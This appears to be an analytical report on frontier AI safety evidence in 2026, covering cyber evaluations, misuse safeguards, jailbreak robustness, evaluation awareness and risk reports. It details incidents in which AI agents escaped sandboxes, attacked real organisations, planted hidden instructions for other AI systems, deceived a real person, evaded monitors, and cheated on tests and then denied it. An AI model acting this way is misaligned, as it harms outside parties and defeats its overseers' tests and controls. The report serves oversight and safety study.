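The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solved it in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

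AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful attack cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

These results have several caveats. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most companies rely on.

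The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. It seems right to weigh both points, since a company with a good security team has less to fear than the headline suggests, while one with old, badly maintained systems may have more.

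AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results indicate what an attacker might do with a stolen copy of a model or after getting past every protection. They don't show how often the safeguards would have stopped the attack.

### How long a margin measured in February would have lasted

AISI also tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's November 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every 8 months, which AISI had revised to every 4.7 months by February 2026.

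Suppose that in early February a company wanted its next models to stay below a cyber threshold for a year, and relied on the November estimate. A year is one and a half doublings at that rate, so the threshold would have to be about 2.8 times (2^1.5) the level of its current model. At the February rate, one and a half doublings take only seven months, so the margin would have run out in early September, about when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The timing matches partly by coincidence, because OpenAI doesn't define its threshold as a task length.

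The table gives the same calculation for other margins. The last column is a hypothetical faster rate.

| Threshold divided by measured level | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.7 months | 2.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 4.7 months | 3 months |
| 2.8 | 12 months | 7 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 | 21 months | 12 months | 7.8 months |

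Even the 4.7-month column was probably too optimistic. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tests had become too easy to measure the two models' abilities precisely. Even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

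AISI's estimates have other weaknesses. Experts estimated how long most of the tasks would take a human, without timing anyone, and the trend is based on a small number of models. But leaving out any single model only moves the February figure to between 4.1 and 5 months, so the company in the example would still have lost its margin several months early.

OpenAI's cheaper models show how quickly a margin can disappear. On 22 September, the company released GPT-6 Sol and rated it High, below Critical. Sol succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts on the test with recent V8 flaws. Eight weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and rated it Critical. The new model scored 50.5% on what appears to be the same test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

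A company's measurement of how far its models were from a cyber threshold was therefore of little use in 2026 unless the company repeated it every month or two. The Astra models have already reached the threshold, so limiting their cyber risk depends entirely on the safeguards.

### Covering the ways to misuse a model

A company first has to show that its safeguards cover the harms it's worried about. OpenAI planned for three cyber catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It also considered attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread the pieces across several sessions or accounts.

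The first safeguard is Astra's training to refuse harmful requests. A fast filter then checks every conversation for biological, chemical or cyber content and passes any it finds to a second model, which decides whether to block the answer. For riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activity and pauses an answer if it suggests that something harmful is coming.

Whether the safeguards cover enough depends on who decides what's harmful. On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of requests with both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, tested a version with safeguards on its own questions. Astra refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

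By SecureBio's standard, about one request in six got an answer. Some of those answers may have been harmless, and OpenAI may have deliberately allowed questions that SecureBio would block. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would think the safeguards had almost no gaps.

OpenAI is less worried about a single biological answer getting past its safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help with different steps. This is plausible, given how many steps novices failed at in the laboratory trial. This reasoning is much weaker for cyber attacks, where one answer containing a working exploit could be enough.

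### Holding up against experts

The safeguards also have to withstand skilled attackers. OpenAI tested Astra's training, without the filters, against a fixed set of jailbreaks. The cyber attacks in this set succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 41% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of this improvement comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. It used attacks designed to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI discloses this, and it took half the prompts from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training. A new attack designed against Astra might still succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

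The filters should lower the rate further. If they catch 95% of what gets past the model, and the two layers fail independently, about 0.4% of attacks succeed (0.085 × 0.05). But a trick that makes a request look innocent to the model may well work on the filters too. If every attack that got past the model also got past the filters, the rate would still be 8.5%. OpenAI sensibly trains its biology filters separately from the model's refusals to make such shared failures less likely, but its published figures don't establish how independent the layers are.

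OpenAI also tested its safeguards against many attacks. One part of its automated testing used about 200,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, and the attackers could see the model's private reasoning and the safeguard rules, which ordinary users can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies then found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

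The published results are good evidence that jailbreaking Astra is hard, but someone could still do it, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist. The results would be easier to interpret if the company had stated how many hours the human testers worked, since under METR's template, safeguards should survive thousands of hours of attempts.

Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, although they were better at hacking. OpenAI responded by making them refuse more. According to Infobae, the company acknowledges that this hinders some legitimate security research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi praised OpenAI for reporting the problem plainly but considered it only partly fixed.

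### Watching accounts

Closing an attacker's account limits the number of attempts. If 0.4% of attempts succeed, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 4%. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and gives the developer another chance to detect them.

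A residual-risk claim needs evidence about accounts as well as individual answers. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly approach its limits and may restrict, suspend or ban them. It also gives suspicious accounts a stricter version of Astra that refuses most security requests with both good and bad uses. Companies that build products on Astra can label their users so that OpenAI can act against one without cutting off the rest. The system card describes these measures but doesn't report how quickly they catch misuse.

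OpenAI gives vetted users much more help through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders who need to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Astra completed 92% of requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw when users had Daybreak Blue access, compared with 2.4% under standard access. This helps defenders, who often can't tell which flaws are urgent until they see them exploited. But it also makes the safeguards depend on how well OpenAI checks who gets access and whether those people keep their accounts secure. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among its threats and requires extra account security from individual members.

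### Keeping the model from being stolen

None of these protections matter if someone steals the model's weights. Stein-Perlman considers theft a bigger problem than misuse through the company's own service.

Security specialists rate protection on a scale from SL1 to SL5, where SL3 should keep out criminal gangs and SL5 should keep out the most capable governments. Stein-Perlman argued that SL3 was appropriate for the models of 2025. Google's claim to have reached SL2 was believable, but SL2 was inadequate by that standard. xAI claimed to be safe from any motivated attacker other than a government, which Stein-Perlman found very implausible.

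Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, which would have been enough. But its security standard did not require protection against employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the model weights. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic added this exception just before it had to meet the standard. The exception matters because an outsider who hacks one of these employees' accounts gets the same access.

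In 2025, OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about security and didn't specify which attackers it could keep out. It has since described more of its controls. It encrypts copies of Astra, limits who can reach them, restricts what can leave its network, and watches for attempts to take the weights. But the security section of the Astra card still doesn't specify which attackers these controls should stop, which was Stein-Perlman's main complaint about OpenAI.

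This gap is more serious than it was in 2025, when a stolen model might have helped with a biological weapon. A thief who stole GPT-6 Astra would get a tool that breaks into hardened software, without the limits that OpenAI cites as the reason it's safe to release.

### Protection before release

A model can do damage before any customer uses it, through its own actions or those of the developer's staff. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it was already using the model internally. The tests behind the announcement came from the previous few days, and OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before. Astra had probably been under weaker controls for a while with most of the ability those tests measured.

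OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It later added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it as a coding agent. These were good responses, but OpenAI could make them only once it had test results. To avoid the same gap next time, it would need to test more often during training or apply the strict controls before it has results.

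OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulations with its cyber filters off.

### What the four companies have disclosed

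The next table summarises the companies' disclosures. OpenAI's column describes GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The other columns are based on Stein-Perlman's August 2025 review, which dealt mainly with biological safeguards. The difference in dates favours OpenAI, so the table can't be used as a current ranking of the companies.

| | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 | Google, 2025 | xAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
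| Coverage of misuse | Threat scenarios, layers of filters, limits on dual-use help | Reasonable outline of a plan built on filters | Almost no information | "Filters", without an explanation |
| Expert attacks | Refusal rates, automated attacks, four outside companies | Decent evidence of robustness | None | Reported 1% harmful answers under jailbreak |
| Accounts | Review, restriction, bans, vetted access | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
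| Model weights | List of controls, no stated attacker | Criminals and corporate spies, but not many insiders | SL2 | Non-state attackers, without justification |
| Internal use and misalignment | Isolation, monitoring, tests before wider internal use | Promise of a detailed safety argument for more capable models | Good plan in outline, few details | Tests for lying, with retraining if needed |

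The weakest evidence in 2025 came from xAI. It reported that its model answered almost no harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that the model answered direct questions about making a nerve agent. The filters may have been deliberately narrow and effective within those limits, but nobody outside xAI could tell without a description of what they were supposed to block.

Stein-Perlman had a higher opinion of OpenAI's and especially Anthropic's biological safeguards, but didn't consider either company's evidence a complete argument for safety. It was also unclear whether some companies kept their safeguards on all the time. OpenAI's Astra card is much better than most of what Stein-Perlman reviewed, particularly on attacks and internal use. Anthropic has since extended its biology safeguards, including for Claude Opus 5.5.

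The cyber evidence counts against one of Stein-Perlman's reasons for expecting misuse through a company's service to be a fairly small problem. The reason was that everyone would notice the misuse before it became catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering the model. That may be true of biological weapons, which take a long time to make. But if an attacker has already used a model to write an exploit, the exploit keeps working after the company withdraws the model, until someone finds the flaw and everyone affected installs the fix.

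## Loss of control: evidence about how a model behaves

Filters and account bans stop people from misusing a model, but they do much less to stop a model from attacking something nobody asked it to attack, which is one of developers' concerns about loss of control.

Loss of control requires a model to have both the ability and the propensity to do something people can't stop or undo, so good evidence that it lacks either one would be reassuring. A model that misbehaves a lot is still fairly safe if it can't hide anything, and one that never misbehaves is safe however capable it is.

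Thresholds work well for abilities because abilities mostly build on one another. A model that can complete eight-hour tasks can usually complete four-hour ones. A model's propensities depend much more on the situation. For example, a coding agent might leave its monitor alone in ordinary work but switch it off whenever the monitor blocks a task. Testers who try 90 ordinary tasks and 10 blocked ones would report that the agent disables its monitor 10% of the time, which is not its rate in either situation.

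The tolerable rate also depends on how often the model acts. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If one decision in a million were an attempt at sabotage, Anthropic would face more than a thousand attempts a month. At the same rate, someone who asked the model for one decision a day would face an attempt about once every 2,700 years.

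### How much of AI research AI does

The most important ability for loss of control is doing AI research. A model that does most of its developer's research could speed that research up beyond what people can check, and it would have many chances to sabotage the work. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 met neither condition of its threshold for AI research. The model was still far from replacing the company's research staff, and internal measures showed no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

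Five days earlier, the company had published a figure that seems to point the other way. According to its new R&D Automation Index, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude leads a task, meaning that it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction.

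To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then researched how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. This is a slightly odd way to measure Claude's contribution, because the two models may share blind spots about what Claude does well.

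Even if 26% is exactly right, it doesn't contradict the finding on acceleration. If AI made the work it leads instantaneous and the other 74% took as long as before, research as a whole would run only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). This estimate is rough because it treats the index as a share of working time, but Anthropic rated tasks rather than hours.

The bigger unknown is the 64% or so of the work that people and AI do together. If AI makes the work it leads ten times as fast and the shared work 1.3 times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 1.6:

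1 ÷ (0.26/10 + 0.64/1.3 + 0.10) ≈ 1.6

If the shared work goes 1.7 times as fast, the overall speed roughly doubles. So whether Anthropic is near its threshold depends heavily on how much time AI saves at AL3, which the index doesn't measure.

Faster work also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. A researcher whose agent writes an experiment in ten minutes may still wait a week for the computing power to run it. Some of the tasks Claude leads may be ones nobody would have bothered with before.

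Anthropic's finding is therefore plausible, but it may not stay true for long. If the share of work that Claude leads grows over the next six months as it did over the last six, it will exceed half. That work alone could then, in principle, double the speed of research.

Anthropic writes in its card that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular AI research contest. It looked at whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said that it wasn't meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The card's wording could easily give readers the impression that an outsider had confirmed the determination.

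In the spring, METR had reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned the survey evidence and argued that the case overlooked acceleration before full automation. Both objections are good, because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and research could run dangerously fast while humans still do part of it. The current threshold partly addresses these objections, because a doubling of progress counts even if the model can't replace anyone.

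The tests are also becoming too easy for the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing published results, where AI scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The company concedes that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". That's a bit harsh now that Anthropic publishes an index, but the decision still rests on the company's judgement of its own productivity.

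OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

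It's hard to say how this relates to OpenAI's thresholds. An intern ranks below the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High, but most interns can't do several days of a skilled researcher's work. If OpenAI reported a share of tasks, like Anthropic's 26%, outsiders could at least follow the trend.

### Testing what a model tends to do

Behavioural tests put a model in invented situations and record what it does. Anthropic's main test is an automated audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse. The company also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real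 incidents.

A model that got through 2,000 independent scenarios without a serious failure could still fail up to 0.15% of the time, by the same calculation as for the biology trials. At that rate, it would fail 1,500 times in a million tasks. The limit holds only if the scenarios are a fair sample of real use, which nobody can guarantee.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs narrower tests, including one that checks whether a model continues with sabotage. It found that Claude Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and was much more likely to give misleading output that didn't match its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, didn't appear to do either. The institute warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

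AISI also counts how often models cheat in its cyber tests, meaning that they take a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach their goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers questioned the models afterwards, the models often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

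Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, looks for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. On 9 July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This is reassuring only to the extent that those models are safe. It also provides little evidence about the risk of a model going too far in pursuit of its assigned task, which turned out to be the more pressing problem that month.

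### Anthropic's case that its models are safe

Test scores alone can't establish that a model won't act against its developer, so Anthropic has begun to publish its full argument about that risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. (A misaligned model is one whose aims or behaviour conflict with what its developers intend.) Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 reached about the same conclusion in February 2026.

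Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight main claims. One is that the models probably can't do much harm covertly. Another is that the expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. The hardest to support is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment across its behaviour.

Anthropic gives four reasons for this last claim: experience with its earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It says each reason makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they make it "very unlikely". Combining the reasons this way works if they are independent, but the company's confidence in its earlier models comes partly from the same kind of tests. If a misaligned model could pass those tests now, earlier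 misaligned models might have passed them too.

The report is fairly frank about where it could be wrong. It lists the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, although that's hard to count as independent evidence.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages missing from the public one, along with a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though METR wanted further analysis in places. According to a machine-written summary on the site PulseAugur, METR also generally agreed that the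 risk of catastrophe was low. METR's main disagreements were that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

Anthropic has since become slightly less confident. In July, it rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low". Between then and September, it found three real break-ins by its own models. In September, following its August report, it described the risk for Opus 5.5 as "low".

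### When a model recognises a test

The main objection to all behavioural evidence is that a model may recognise when it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which can greatly weaken a safety argument. Suppose a developer thinks there's a 10% chance that its model is seriously misaligned, and its tests would catch such a model 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). But if the tests would catch it only 30% of the time because it often recognises them, the developer would see the same passing result and the chance would still be about 7% (0.07 ÷ 0.97).

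In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. The model often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Meta disclosed the finding in its report, did a follow-up analysis, and released Muse Spark as the model behind its AI assistant.

Meta deserves credit for commissioning the test and publishing an awkward result. But the same report cites Muse Spark's low deception rates as a good sign, and those rates are weak evidence if the model was honest because it suspected a test. To show that the release was sound, a follow-up has to examine how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, in situations close enough to the dangerous ones for the results to apply.

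Models seem to have become more aware of tests as training has changed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports test awareness rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also describes models that reason about what the grader will reward and search for the file containing the grading script. A training method that rewards high scores could plausibly teach a model to do this.

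Researchers can also test how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour by directly increasing or reducing that awareness. Hobbhahn reports that removing it increases covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduces such behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and most other results barely changed. These results are somewhat reassuring for this one model, but they mean that ordinary tests made it look a little better than it was.

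Most of these rates count only the times a model states that it may be being tested. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the main way to detect this awareness is to read the model's written reasoning, and expects more capable models to be better at hiding it. A falling rate could therefore mean that a model notices tests less often or that it mentions them less often.

### What agents did to real systems

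In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets. Axios reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

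The flaw in the test environment doesn't fully explain the incident, because the agents had to find and exploit it, and they then attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. The attack refutes any assumption that OpenAI could contain its agents or would quickly notice if it hadn't. OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for how often a model may exceed its instructions, so the attack doesn't refute a published margin.

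The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the environment. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into another machine, so they attacked the systems they found.

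The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Its reasoning had correctly identified this as a real attack if the internet was real, but it then talked itself into believing that everything was staged, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.
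- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the research model, and mostly for Mythos 5. A security student who attacked a real machine after the teacher promised that everything on the network was fake wouldn't have bad intentions. But Opus 4.7 worked out that it was attacking a real company and carried on. A better network configuration would have prevented the attack without making the model any safer.

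Anthropic also says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. This is true of the runs it describes, but a model can also be out of control if it pursues its assigned task too hard. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best and cautiously suggests that models may be improving, but one run of the newest model is not enough to tell.

The incidents are consistent with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe is low, because the damage was far from catastrophic. But they show that an audit can tell us little about rare behaviour. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, 2,000 test scenarios would have only about an 8% chance of producing even one case. The rate could be much lower in ordinary work, since most users don't tell a model to break into things, or higher in settings that nobody has tried.

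Developers worry that evaluation awareness will make a model behave better than it would outside a test. In a hacking exercise, believing it's in a test can also make a model behave worse, because the exercise calls for attacks. Mythos 5 did real harm because it too readily concluded that the world was a simulation.

### The government's own tests

UK AISI then had an incident too, while running one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It found that in 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of noticing it.

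The agents hadn't escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't cover what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The programmer Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this set-up attacked real targets.

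Willison is right about the set-up, which explains how the agents reached real systems but not everything they did there. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI coding systems. AISI called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. This behaviour is stronger evidence about Mythos 5's propensities than its mistake about the software package, because a vague prompt may excuse looking around the internet but is a poor excuse for deceiving someone.

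AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra come closest to contradicting a published claim. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned target. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. OpenAI used these figures at Astra's launch to show how much better the new model behaved.

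AISI ran a different test on a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on systems outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack compromises software that the real target relies on. The attacks were simulated, so they harmed nobody, and an open connection cannot explain them.

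Both sets of results can be accurate. Astra may have learned to avoid the situation in OpenAI's test without becoming more careful in general. It is also much better at hacking, so it will complete more of the attacks it starts, although AISI found that it also attempted them more often. And like Mythos 5, it may have attacked more freely because it suspected a simulation. But OpenAI's 0% describes only one test, and after AISI's tests nobody can use it as evidence that Astra stays within its authorised targets.

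Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for omitting outside findings of this kind from its launch announcement, although the system card included them. The criticism is fair, since far more people read the announcement. OpenAI claims that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions in browsing and workplace settings. AISI's results don't refute this claim, because they come from hacking tasks.

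### What the companies paused

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found suspicious transcripts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) adds that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went two weeks without reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Ghaffary also mentions that OpenAI paused some training, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

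A longer pause followed in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

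These pauses were costly and count in the companies' favour, but the companies made them after agents had already reached outside systems. A safety framework is supposed to stop a company before that happens. OpenAI came closer to this at the end of September, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the release even though its framework sets no limit for that behaviour.

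## Meta's claim for Muse Spark 1.1 put to the test

In its launch post for Muse Spark 1.1, Meta claimed safe margins for all three risks without mentioning that two of the three ratings depend on safeguards. Readers could learn this only from the evaluation report, which Meta published the same day and linked to in the post.

Before safeguards, Meta rates the model "high" for chemical and biological risk and can't rule out "high" for cyber risk, so it can't claim a margin below that level for either. The model could still be well below "critical", the next level up, but Meta doesn't say how far below in its chapters on these risks.

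Meta also describes the cyber finding in two ways. In the report's summary, Meta says the model "demonstrated" capabilities that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. In the cyber chapter, Meta says only that it "cannot rule out" that the model is at the high threshold, and adopts that rating as a precaution. The test results fit the cautious wording better. Meta needs the same safeguards either way, but it can't know the size of its margin if it is unsure which side of the threshold the model is on.

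### Which scores have a limit

The table compares selected results with those of three rival models. The last column gives the limit, if any, that Meta attaches to the score. Results are percentages unless marked otherwise.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 52.0 | 52.1 | – | 44.6 | None |
| Simple hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 | – | 75 in any category triggers harder tests |
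| Reproducing real software flaws (CyberGym) | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 | – | None |
| Full network attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 | – | Arguably one success in ten tries |
| Refusing dangerous biology requests (BioTIER) | 97.7 | 69.2 | 94.9 | 57.7 | At least 80, as an example |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 95.7 | 90.1 | 94.4 | 40.5 | At least 40, as an example |
| Evading monitors (GDM-Stealth) | 2 of 4 tasks | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Human level on each task, as a reference point |

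Muse Spark 1.1 easily meets the minimums for refusals and honesty, but it exceeds the capability limit for hacking puzzles and two of the four for evading monitors. Exceeding these limits doesn't automatically change a model's rating, but it's hard to see a safe margin in these capability results.

### Chemical and biological risk

Muse Spark 1.1 did about as well as GPT-5.5 and far better than human experts on the virology test. It scored 55.2 out of 100 on a set of computational biology tasks, up from 39.2 for the first Muse Spark. Its score on a task about evading the screening of DNA designs rose from 54.1 to 63.2. Meta concluded that the model is more capable than its predecessor but poses no new kind of risk. That may be right, but Meta sets no score at which the risk would change, and the chapter contains no trial of how much the model helps people.

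The refusal results come closer to a measurable margin. With its filters on, the model failed to refuse 2.3% of BioTIER requests, while Meta's example minimum would allow 20%, almost nine times as many. On Meta's own chemical weapons requests, it refused 99.8%.

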